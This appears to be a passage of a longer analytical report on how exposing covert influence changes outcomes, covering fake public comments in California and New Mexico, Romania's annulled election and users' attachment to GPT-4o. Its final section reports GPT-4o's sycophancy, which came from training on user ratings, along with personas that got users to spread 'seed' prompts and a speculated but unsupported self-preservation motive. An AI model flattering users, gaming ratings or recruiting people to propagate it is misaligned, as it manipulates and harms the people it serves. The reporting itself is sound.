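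The district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules before the vote, whereas most agenda items draw a handful of comments. In February 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick for the campaign. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of SoCalGas, the region's gas utility. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid.

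The district's staff had become suspicious and asked 172 of the supposed senders whether they had written. Five replied. Two said they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. The five probably weren't a random sample, since people whose names had been misused had more reason to reply. Even if they were, the true share of people who would deny writing could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

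Staff also found several messages that came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Another email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule his own agency had written, according to Takemura in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. The district still did not conclude that the whole batch was fake. It also did not definitively conclude that AI had written the emails, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

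Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, told the Los Angeles Times that clients can use AI to write letters on the platform, but that this campaign did not. He had earlier said that the company contacted more than half a million people in the region. If each sender wrote once, 20,000 emails would be a response rate of about 4%, which a genuine campaign could plausibly achieve. Clevinger suggested that the three people who denied writing had forgotten doing so. But he would not explain how the company had produced the emails or found the senders, citing confidentiality agreements.

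The evidence therefore shows that there was a paid campaign and that some people's names probably appeared without their consent. It is not known how many people this affected or whether AI wrote any of the text.

### Whether the emails decided the vote

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink went further in a sponsored magazine article two months after the vote, saying CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference". He had a commercial reason to say so, much as the Russian operators of Dark Clark had reason to take credit for other people's hoaxes. After the newspaper began asking questions, he described the emails as one part of a larger effort that included almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups.

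Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* describes a larger effort in which a coalition including SoCalGas persuaded officials from dozens of cities to oppose the rules. SoCalGas defended this as a normal part of rulemaking, according to Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades*. On the day of the vote, the US Attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue the board if it restricted gas appliances. More than 200 people signed up to speak for or against the rules at the meeting.

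Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?*, which a supporter of the rules wrote just after the meeting, blames the rejection on misleading claims by the gas industry and a lack of political courage. It does not mention the emails.

The members who voted no mostly talked about money. Janet Nguyen said the rules would punish ordinary people by making appliances more expensive. Patricia Lock Dawson, the mayor of Riverside, agreed that the board's job was to cut pollution but said Californians were struggling and poverty was a health issue too. Carlos Rodriguez said some of his constituents were ready to run him out of town. The emails may have contributed to that impression, or he may have heard it from people he met.

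With twelve members voting, at least two of the seven opponents would have had to switch sides for the rules to pass. No member is known to have changed position because of the 20,000 emails, though they could plausibly have swayed two hesitant members. The emails probably added to pressure that was already strong, and nobody can say whether the rules would have passed without them.

Exposing the campaign also gives the board only a limited reason to reconsider. It is undercutting evidence, in the sense used earlier. It makes the number of emails a worse guide to public opinion but doesn't show whether a heat pump costs too much. A member who voted no because of the cost can accept that every email was forged and still vote no.

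### What the discovery changed in California

The vote still stands. The board sent the rules back to a committee in June 2025 to consider weaker versions, and as of March 2026 it had announced no date for returning to them. In November 2026, Reyes-Velarde's *New deadline for phaseout of gas water heaters* still described the plan as rejected. Press reports quote none of the seven opponents saying they would now vote differently.

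In March 2026, 22 state and local elected officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules, sent their letter. Mary Nichols, a former chair of the state's air regulator, also called in the Los Angeles Times for an investigation, though she acknowledged that the law on using someone's name in this way might not be clear enough for a prosecution. Takemura reported that month that no formal investigation had begun, and no prosecutor appears to have announced one since.

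California did change its law. Senate Bill 1159, introduced in the same month as the newspaper's investigation, passed its final votes by 74 to 0 and 37 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA SB1159*, 2026) and became law on 30 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). AI systems no longer count as a "person" under the state's laws on open meetings, public records and some other forms of public participation, so agencies may ignore comments from them.

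This would have been little help in June 2025, because the emails carried the names of real people and the agency couldn't tell which of them had agreed. A committee analysis by the California State Assembly also describes an amendment protecting people's right to use AI when they take part, so a resident who asks a chatbot to write her letter still counts as a person. Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill, arguing that it put up barriers to participation and did little about fraud. The law changes who counts as a participant, so it helps with future comments, but nothing in the published summaries suggests that it lets an agency void a vote it has already taken.

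The board hardly needs a power to void its June vote, because a majority can bring the rules back at any time. Voiding the vote would not put the rules into force either, since the board had rejected them and would still have to vote to adopt them. Until it does, the opponents have what they wanted. The rules' first sales target was for 2027.

### A permit still pending in New Mexico

In New Mexico, the public learned of suspicious comments while the state's Environment Department was still deciding whether to grant an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, a large data centre that Oracle is building for OpenAI near the Mexican border. Without the permit, the data centre can't run on its planned power source, a plant of gas-fed fuel cells.

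In June 2026, the news site Source NM reported that three residents had found their names on letters supporting the permit after canvassers for the project approached them. Several elected officials then said they had found their names on letters too, although two of them had never met a canvasser. KANW's *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center* (2026) reports that two of these cases came to light through the confirmation emails that the department's website automatically sends to anyone who comments. Darien Fernandez, a town councillor who runs a land conservation trust, received a message thanking him for his support. An aide to the state representative Cristina Parajón received similar messages, and the department took down those comments after Parajón complained.

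The Southern California agency had to ask 172 people whether they had written the comments submitted in their names, and 167 never answered. In New Mexico, an automatic email immediately alerted some of the victims, at no cost to the department. This works only if the impostor enters the victim's real email address, which a more careful impostor would avoid doing.

The department ordered a public hearing in July, citing the complaints and high public interest. In August it changed its comment portal because of the reports of fraud, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

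On 14 October, the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sent the department an analysis of all 17,419 comments. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*, reports the main patterns:

| Number of comments | What they had in common | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 10,600 | The same letter supporting the project | About 9,000 internet addresses |
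| About 4,700 | Most opposed the permit | 17 internet addresses |
| 22 | Names of officials, local governments and organisations | One computer |

Torrez concluded that a "substantial share" of the comments did not come from members of the public acting on their own. He stressed that he had not established who was responsible for any of the comments or what those responsible intended, and he did not say that AI had written them.

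Some of the patterns have innocent explanations. The project's website offered a form letter, and thousands of real supporters using it would produce identical text from thousands of addresses. An environmental group that collected comments and submitted them together could account for the hundreds that came from one address. The out-of-state phone numbers on most of the supporting letters are harder to explain. The 22 comments from one computer are harder still to explain, because several of the officials named in them told Torrez they had not authorised them.

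With these questions still open, Torrez asked the department to set the flagged comments aside, mark them as unverified and keep the records. He also wanted the hearing officer to rule on whether they should count as evidence of public interest, and suggested reopening the comment period if nobody could verify them. If the two large groups do not overlap, they make up about 85% of the total, so setting both aside would leave the department with roughly 2,100 to 2,700 comments.

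The permit has since been delayed for other reasons. The state's Supreme Court rejected two challenges to the project in September, allowing the process to resume (KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026)). In October the developers changed the design of the power plant. Ashraf's *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay* reports that the developers then gave up their right to a decision by 23 November, apparently to avoid a refusal. On 3 November, the developers and the department asked to cancel a hearing due to start on 7 December, because the department needed more time to review the new design. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reports that the decision will probably fall to the administration of the incoming governor, Deb Haaland, who has promised to pause large data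 centre projects on her first day.

If the state refuses the permit, the refusal will therefore be little evidence of how much exposure matters. The discovery did give officials a chance to discount the comments before relying on them, without having to reverse a decision.

### When early discovery made little difference

The San Francisco Bay Area had a smaller version of the Southern California case. A business-backed group called the Common Sense Coalition used Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI, to email members of the regional air board. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) reports that a watchdog obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request, and that the San Francisco Chronicle found at least 10 people who had not agreed to the emails sent in their names. The emails went privately to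 board members, so other residents could not spot their own names.

This became public in March 2026, months before the board voted on changes to its own rule on gas water heaters. On 4 November, the board delayed the rule by a year, to January 2028, and added exemptions for low-income owners and for homes where an electric heater would be hard to install (Bay Area Air District, *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments*, 2026). Reyes-Velarde reports that the vote was 16 to 1 and that the exemptions could reduce the rule's expected pollution cuts by about half.

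The senders' side got part of what it wanted even though the board had plenty of time to disregard the emails, but this doesn't show that the emails worked. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, links them to the water heater rule, but the Sierra Club describes them as asking for studies of the economic effects of air regulations in general. Apartment owners had openly raised similar worries about cost. SPUR, an urban policy group that supports the rule, said the exemptions largely matched what environmental groups had asked for. If the board would have heard the same complaint without the 85 emails, discounting them would have made no difference.

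### The net neutrality comments of 2017

Fake comments were a problem before language models could write them. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018) describes bots that submitted comments in the names of living and dead people.

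New York's attorney general was already investigating suspected fake comments when the FCC voted to repeal net neutrality rules in December 2017. The commission said it had not relied on comments without substance, which included the suspected fakes.

The full extent of the fraud emerged only in May 2021, when the New York investigation reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million of them in favour of repeal, and one college student had submitted 7.7 million against it.

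By then the repeal had been in force for almost three years, and a federal appeals court had largely upheld it. The FCC restored net neutrality in April 2024, after a change of president gave it a new majority. Another appeals court struck down the restored rules in January 2025, ruling that the commission had no legal power to impose them. Neither the restoration nor the second ruling was a response to the fake comments.

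Fake comments discovered after a decision are hard to use against it, because an agency can say, as the FCC did, that it weighs the arguments in comments and doesn't count them like votes. If that is true, millions of fakes make no difference to the outcome. A challenger who disputes the claim has to disprove it, and American federal courts generally overturn an agency's decision over a procedural error only if the error did some harm. The same defence would be less convincing from the Southern California board, whose members include elected politicians and are likely to care how many voters are angry.

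### Why timing matters so much

Before a decision, doubt about the comments is enough to justify asking officials to disregard them or delay a vote. Torrez could ask officials to set thousands of comments aside while admitting that he didn't know who had sent them. If the Southern California board had heard before its meeting that three out of five supposed senders denied writing, it could have postponed the vote for a month to check. The denials changed nothing after the vote. Undoing a decision takes a new majority or a court, and either will want to know how many comments were fake and whether they affected the result. A Romanian court annulled a presidential election, but nobody has come close to getting the Southern California vote undone over the heater emails.

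Someone who wants to influence a single decision therefore needs the deception to last only until the vote. In Southern California, it lasted until eight months after the vote. A short comment period makes such deception easier, but confirmation emails and early spot checks can help an agency detect it in time. The Southern California district has considered requiring human verification for every comment.

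AI could make early detection harder. The New Mexico comments stood out largely because one letter was repeated thousands of times. CiviClick already offers AI tools for writing custom letters, and a model could easily give each of 10,000 supporters a different style and complaint. The wording would then provide no clues, though internet addresses and confirmation emails still would.

Discounting comments also harms people who wrote honestly. Most of the 4,700 comments from 17 addresses in New Mexico opposed the permit, and some of their authors may have used a campaign group's website in good faith. Dylan Plummer, a campaign adviser for the Sierra Club, told Planning Magazine that AI comments make all comments less credible, and that the checks agencies add in response will discourage real people from taking part. An interest group that expects to lose the public argument might be content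 with that result, because officials who stop trusting comments will also stop listening to its opponents.

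## Romania's annulled presidential election

On 6 December 2024, two days before the run-off, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election because covert online promotion had influenced voters in favour of the first-round winner. There was no sign that anyone had tampered with the ballots or the count. Voters remained free to vote the same way again, and in May 2025 a similar candidate easily won the first round of the rerun.

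### From 3% in the polls to first place

Călin Georgescu, an anti-Western nationalist running as an independent, polled at about 3% two weeks before the first round. A late AtlasIntel poll put him at 8.1%. On 24 November 2024 he came first with 22.94% of the vote, according to Cotidianul's *Nicușor Dan*. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right candidate, came second with 19.18%, and the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, missed the run-off with 19.15%.

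*2 ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* (2026), a chronology on the news site Ziare.com, reports that the Supreme Council of National Defence announced on 28 November that Georgescu had received preferential treatment on TikTok. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December, after a recount. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the intelligence services and the interior ministry that described coordinated online promotion of Georgescu, suspicious campaign funding and hostile cyber activity.

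The court then reopened the matter on its own initiative and unanimously annulled the whole election, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the run-off. *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the court's grounds. Material promoting one candidate lacked the labels that Romanian law requires on election advertising, and misuse of social media algorithms had given him an unfair advantage. He had also declared that his campaign cost nothing, which the declassified notes contradicted.

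### The small role of AI and the unknown sponsor

The court also blamed "artificial intelligence", but Dobrescu's summary gives no example of what an AI did. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a study of researchers' access to platform data, lists three methods that journalists and intelligence agencies had reported: a network of accounts that generated fake engagement, an undisclosed influencer marketing campaign, and the use of TikTok's livestream gifts to boost political content. None of these requires AI-written messages. TikTok's recommendation system is a form of AI, but it chooses which videos people see and does not write persuasive messages. The case therefore provides evidence about reversing covert influence, but almost none about how persuasive AI is.

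It is still unclear who organised and paid for the promotion. Some accounts of the ruling, including International IDEA's *Presidential Elections, 4 and 18 May 2025*, state that the court found Russian meddling. But the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, points out in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) that the ruling does not explicitly mention foreign influence.

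Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun, thinks there was Russian influence but agrees that it was not the legal reason for the annulment. In June 2026 he said the prosecutor general had shown that Russian companies were behind the operation (HotNews.ro's *Raportul privind anularea alegerilor, „într-un termen rezonabil”, anunță Nicușor Dan*). In November he said investigators were still tracing the money (Știrile ProTV's *Nicuşor Dan, despre raportul privind anularea alegerilor*). He had promised a full public report since taking office but had not published it by the second anniversary of the annulment.

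The Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR), a far-right party that opposed the annulment, published its own 436-page report in November 2026. Antena 3's *Ce scrie în raportul AUR despre alegeri* quotes its claim that the National Liberal Party, then in government, paid for the unlabelled TikTok campaign through a Romanian agency. The influencers supposedly didn't know whom they were promoting. AUR has an obvious interest in this version, but *The Great Data Standoff* also describes influencers praising an unnamed ideal candidate. If the influencers didn't know, they laundered the campaign, much like the editors who ran columns by invented journalists.

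The two sides also disagree about the fake accounts. AUR says the declassified notes gave an unsourced figure of 25,000 accounts, which TikTok said in writing was unproven. Dan cites a later TikTok report of 27,000 accounts acting in coordination. He concedes that this ground for the annulment, unlike the other two, was not evident at the time.

### The rerun

In March 2025 the election authorities barred Georgescu from running again. ODIHR's *Romania Repeat Presidential Election 4 and 18 May 2025* (2025), the report of an international observer mission, criticises the authorities for rejecting two candidates because of earlier court rulings, when no law explicitly excluded those candidates. George Simion, AUR's leader, ran in Georgescu's place. Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, ran as a pro-European independent.

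| Candidate | First round, November 2024 | First round, May 2025 | Run-off, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Călin Georgescu | 22.94% | not on the ballot | not on the ballot |
| George Simion | 13.86% | 40.96% | 46.4% |
| Nicușor Dan | did not run | 20.99% | 53.6% |

Dan won the run-off by more than 829,000 votes. Simion conceded, then asked the Constitutional Court to annul this election too, alleging foreign interference. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the court unanimously refused.

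The methods of covert promotion behind the annulled result were still in use during the rerun. ODIHR's observers found that inauthentic accounts had boosted or suppressed messages from both finalists.

### What Georgescu's voters did

Polls show no sign that Georgescu's supporters abandoned him when they learned about the promotion. In polls on the run-off against Lasconi, Sociopol put him at 60% on 27–29 November, around the time of the defence council's announcement, and at 63% on 3–4 December. AtlasIntel had him at 45.3% and then 47.0%. These changes are small enough to be due to chance, but the polls would have shown a collapse in his support.

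Only one of these run-off polls, conducted by IRES on 17–20 December, came after the annulment. In it, 48% chose Georgescu and 29% Lasconi, which gives him 62% of those who picked one of the two. IRES had no earlier run-off poll to compare this with, and different pollsters' results varied by about 15 points. The pollsters had also badly underestimated Georgescu in November, so none of these figures deserves much confidence on its own.

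Georgescu was not on the ballot in the rerun, so the result could not show whether voters had stopped supporting him. The vote for candidates like him did not shrink, however. He and Simion together won 36.8% in November 2024, and Simion alone won 40.96% six months later on nearly the same turnout. The simplest explanation is that most of Georgescu's voters moved to Simion, though only a survey that followed the same people through both elections could confirm it.

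Simion then lost because the vote against him grew, not because his side's supporters deserted it. Turnout rose from 53.21% to 64.72% between the two rounds, according to International IDEA. Simion received 5.3 million votes in the run-off, about 1.9 million more than he and Georgescu had won together in November. Many of these voters may have liked neither candidate, since a run-off offers only two choices.

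This fits the experiments in which people learned who was behind an argument but nobody rebutted it. The declassified notes gave voters a reason to distrust Georgescu's popularity on TikTok but did not show that he was wrong about Romania, so a voter who had come to like his views could keep them. Many of his supporters probably also distrusted the officials who released the notes. Nobody knows how many votes the promotion won, so nobody can calculate what share of them he kept.

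Much of the anger was directed at the court. Tens of thousands of people joined a protest that AUR organised in Bucharest on 12 January 2025, and the decision to bar Georgescu led to violent clashes in March. Lasconi, who would have faced him in the run-off, called the annulment illegal and immoral at the time. She still blames it for the state of the country, according to Gândul's *Elena Lasconi îndeamnă AUR să „își vadă de treabă*.

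It is harder to say whether the annulment lowered trust in elections among Romanians generally. Turnout is a poor measure of trust, because people also vote when they are angry or afraid of the other candidate. It was slightly higher in the first round of the rerun than in November, and almost ten points higher in the run-off than in 2019. Measuring the annulment's effect would take surveys that asked the same question about elections before and after it.

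### Whether the court was right

The court's defenders argue that an election won through hidden spending is unfair. Ciolacu called the annulment "the only correct solution", though he had missed the run-off by 2,740 votes and his party stood to gain from a new election. In November 2026 the Presidential Administration, which Dan now heads, replied to AUR's report. According to Mediafax's *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment*, it admitted that the court's evidence had been incomplete because there was too little time to check it, but said later checks had confirmed it. It also argued that Georgescu's rise from 3% to 23% in two weeks showed that the distortion had affected the result.

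That last argument is weak. The rise shows that many people decided late or that the polls had missed them. It doesn't separate the effect of illegal promotion from the effect of a message that voters liked.

Georgescu finished about 351,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu, so covert promotion would have had to win him about a sixth of his votes to get him into the run-off, assuming those voters would otherwise have stayed at home. It would have needed to win fewer if some of them would otherwise have voted for Ciolacu. A much smaller effect could have decided whether Lasconi or Ciolacu faced him, because so few votes separated them.

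Whether the published evidence justifies the annulment depends on the standard of proof. The Venice Commission thinks a court should annul an election only if irregularities may have changed the outcome, but shouldn't require proof that they did. It lists Romania among the countries whose law appears to require that irregularities more likely than not changed the outcome. The evidence doesn't clearly meet that stricter standard, because nobody has estimated how many votes the promotion won.

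The Venice Commission declined to examine the facts or judge the ruling, though critics often cite it against the court. Its general standards still raise difficulties for the court. Under these standards, the candidates affected must have some form of hearing, the decision must set out the violations and the evidence precisely, and a court should not rely solely on classified intelligence. The Romanian intelligence notes were public by the time of the ruling, but readers still had to take much of their content on trust. The Romanian rights group APADOR-CH concluded in *The 2024 cancellation of the Romanian presidential elections violated several democratic standards* that the procedure fell short.

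Another critic, Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained no concrete evidence of Russian involvement. His objection is stronger against what politicians said about the ruling than against the ruling itself, which relied on funding and unequal exposure. Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected his case in March 2025 because the right he relied on covers only elections to a legislature. The court stresses in its *Q&A* (2025) that it did not rule on the annulment or on whether the election was fair.

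The remedy is open to criticism even if the evidence was good enough. AUR argues that Romanian law allows the court only to repeat the affected round with the same candidates, and only after proven fraud. The Presidential Administration replies that this provision governs complaints from candidates and does not limit the court's own constitutional duty to oversee presidential elections (Dima (2026), in *Raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor din 2024, contestat de Administrația Prezidențială*). Barring Georgescu went further than annulling the election, and the Venice Commission had found in 2009 that most of its member states let a candidate whose violations caused an annulment run again.

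Barring Georgescu also makes it impossible to know whether informed voters would have rejected him. A rerun that included him, with advertising labelled and spending declared, would have tested that, but it would also have risked electing a man who, according to the court, had broken the law to get that far.

Two years later, Romanian lawyers still disagree about the annulment. Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Constitutional Court, called it a black stain on the court's history in an interview with Novacovici and Hera (*Anularea alegerilor rămâne o pată neagră în istoria Curții Constituționale*, 2026).

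### What made the reversal possible

Romania cancelled a national election within two days of declassifying the evidence, whereas the Southern California air board's vote still stands after the discovery of the disputed emails. One reason is that Romania's constitution gave a single court the job of overseeing presidential elections, so the court did not need to persuade voters or candidates. The court also read this role as a power to act without waiting for a complaint.

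Officials also carried out the ruling. Iohannis stayed on as president, the government organised a new election, and the police kept order. Georgescu and AUR called the decision a judicial coup but asked supporters to stop protesting in the streets, according to PISM (2024), a Polish research institute.

Prosecutors allege that on 7 December 2024 Georgescu met Horațiu Potra, the leader of a group of mercenaries, to plan violence in Bucharest. Romania Insider's *Court rules to continue coup d’état trial* reports that police stopped Potra's group that night and found knives, axes, pistols and explosives. Georgescu denies the charges. In March 2026 an appeal court excluded much of the evidence against him, according to La Verità's *Romania, si sgretolano le accuse dietro l’annullamento delle elezioni*, an article sympathetic to him. The High Court nevertheless cleared the trial to go ahead in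 August (Dumitrescu (2026), *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). A conviction would show that the annulment nearly met armed resistance, but it would not establish who paid for the TikTok promotion.

Timing mattered most, because removing Georgescu would have been much harder if the promotion had come to light only after he took office. Iohannis's term was due to end on 21 December, though it is uncertain whether Georgescu would have succeeded him, since AtlasIntel's polls showed a close race and Sociopol's a landslide. The Venice Commission found no clear international standard for annulling an election after the winner has taken office, and some countries don't allow it at all. The evidence might also have stayed secret for longer, because the court acted on notes that the president had declassified, and Georgescu would have held that office.

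## GPT-4o and the users who knew it was an AI

People who used ChatGPT in 2025 knew all along that they were talking to an AI, whereas many Romanians learned only after voting that somebody had covertly promoted Georgescu. Some ChatGPT users had grown attached to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and kept as the default for 451 days. When the company withdrew it, thousands campaigned to get it back. Telling them that GPT-4o was an AI could not have changed their minds, because they already knew.

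### Withdrawn, restored and retired

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that users got no notice period. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a user accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch and said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

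OpenAI relented within a day. On 8 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back. On 12 August he announced that all paying users had it again and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* reported that free users had lost it permanently.

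On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed in GPT-5, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI did not mention safety in the announcement. By then several families had sued the company, and seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

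The campaigners disputed the 0.1% figure. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, and according to a petition from February 2026, ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5, so they had to switch back by hand. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users would be 190,000 people, based on a 2025 estimate of 190 million.

Still, by another 2025 estimate, GPT-4o answered about 65% of ChatGPT queries before GPT-5 replaced it. Most people apparently moved to whatever model ChatGPT offered by default, so their habit was using ChatGPT rather than GPT-4o.

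Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in custom chatbots until 3 April 2026. Developers can still use two text versions through OpenAI's API, but OpenAI plans to shut those versions down on 14 January 2027.

### What tied users to the model

Two studies examined the protesters' posts on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6.3% did both. More than half of the posts fitted none of the study's categories, and about two thirds of the rest expressed attachment.

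Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to analyse gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. The most common reasons were:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
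|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The way it talked and the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |

A post could count towards two reasons. Neither sample represents ChatGPT's users, because people who didn't mind losing GPT-4o had little reason to use the hashtag. The posts Lai studied came from just 381 accounts, and Lai warns that people may exaggerate their grief or outrage when writing for an audience.

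Much of this attachment resembles identification, Kelman's term for influence that a person accepts because she values her relationship with its source. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Others relied on GPT-4o more as a familiar tool that they had spent months learning to use well. The two studies show influence over what people did, such as petitioning OpenAI to keep GPT-4o. Neither measured whether GPT-4o had changed anyone's opinions on other subjects.

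Earlier research found similar bonds with companion apps, though in small samples. Wu describes interviews by Skjuve and colleagues with 18 users of Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner, and a later 12-week study of 25 users. Relationships generally developed gradually as people kept talking to the chatbot. Banks found that after another app, Soulmate, shut down, users who thought their companion could move to another service tried to recreate it there, while those who saw it as part of the app mourned it as a death.

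Lai thinks the GPT-4o protesters mostly saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model, which left them no option but to protest. Wu's figures are consistent with this, since only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives.

Users often called GPT-4o's successors cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims with a clinical assessment of several GPT models and concluded that their empathy had not changed. If that is right, a newer model could be just as empathetic and still fail to replace the one people were used to.

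### What the admission of flattery changed

Before GPT-4o was first withdrawn, users had learned that an update had made it praise them too readily, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began undoing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained the likely causes. The company trains its models by rewarding responses that score well on several measures. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, partly because users in a small trial seemed to like it. The company also acknowledged that sycophancy could make people too emotionally reliant on the model.

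This partly disclosed how the model came to please people, but not any plan to manipulate them. Nobody seems to have surveyed the same users before and after the disclosure, so its effect on their attachment is unknown. It clearly did not end every user's attachment, because the protests came just over three months later. A petition to keep the model, which began in April 2025, had 23,930 signatures by October 2026.

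However, the protests are weak evidence of how OpenAI's admission affected users' attachment. Some protesters may never have heard of it. Others could have believed it and stayed attached, since OpenAI blamed one short-lived update and described the version it restored as more balanced. Users whose attachment did weaken probably stopped using GPT-4o without posting about it under #keep4o.

Experiments also suggest that warning users about flattery has a limited effect. The sycophancy warnings described earlier lowered trust in a version of GPT-4o but did not detectably reduce its influence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) mathematically modeled users who update their beliefs perfectly on the evidence they receive. Telling these users that the chatbot might be sycophantic made spirals into false belief rarer but did not eliminate them.

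People's attachment to GPT-4o also complicates the case. The admission gave them a reason to doubt its praise, but those who valued its company at night had enjoyed that company even if the praise was inaccurate.

Users reacted strongly to a different disclosure. In late September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI had announced the plan earlier that month, but many users still felt deceived. A new petition asked the company to stop passing other models off as GPT-4o. These users didn't mind talking to an AI, but they cared a great deal which one it was. The backlash was against OpenAI, and the company's response and trustworthiness were the most common theme in Wu's data, at 15.3% of posts.

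### Users who spread their chatbot's messages

Some people did much more for their chatbots than sign a petition. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) describes Reddit users who said they had "awakened" a persona, a character that a chatbot keeps up across conversations. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April.

The users posted manifestos that their personas had written, often about spirals and consciousness, and some campaigned for AI rights. Many also shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked, even on GPT-5. She traced the vast majority of cases to GPT-4o, although the evidence for which model someone had used was often circumstantial.

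Lopez searched by hand through, by her estimate, hundreds if not thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and avoided using AI for the research. She did not count the cases or compare them with other ChatGPT users, so her research can't show how common they were. She thinks heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism, among other traits, made people susceptible, but this is her impression from public posts.

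Other research supports parts of the account. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a ritual message to preserve its personality despite safeguards, then pasted the message into several conversations. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), researchers evolved texts that spread from one AI agent to another, and found recurring themes of resonance, consciousness and the model as a carrier of memory. Language models may tend towards such themes even without a human believer, but those experiments don't show why people would pass the texts on.

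A commenter on Lopez's post argued that users who post strange texts to help what they believe is a sentient being in distress are acting out of misguided altruism. Comparing them to the hosts of a parasite, the commenter said, explains little, like describing Christianity as a kind of text that infects people without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity played a large part, but thought that the personas had also inflated users' sense of their own importance. She calls a persona parasitic only when it does tangible harm, whether or not the user is willing.

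*Persona Parasitology* treats the pattern of text, rather than the persona, as the parasite. Patterns that prompt people to copy them will become more common, and like chain letters, they can spread without any intent of their own. The essay predicted that distinct strains, each suited to a different way of spreading, would appear by late 2026, and said that their absence would count against the theory. Nobody appears to have published a test of this prediction.

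Lopez also thinks it most likely that the behaviour mostly arose without a plan and that the personas were typically not malicious. She wonders whether GPT-4o's return in August was entirely luck, since its users had campaigned for it so effectively. But she presents no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself, and the protesters had many reasons of their own for wanting it back.

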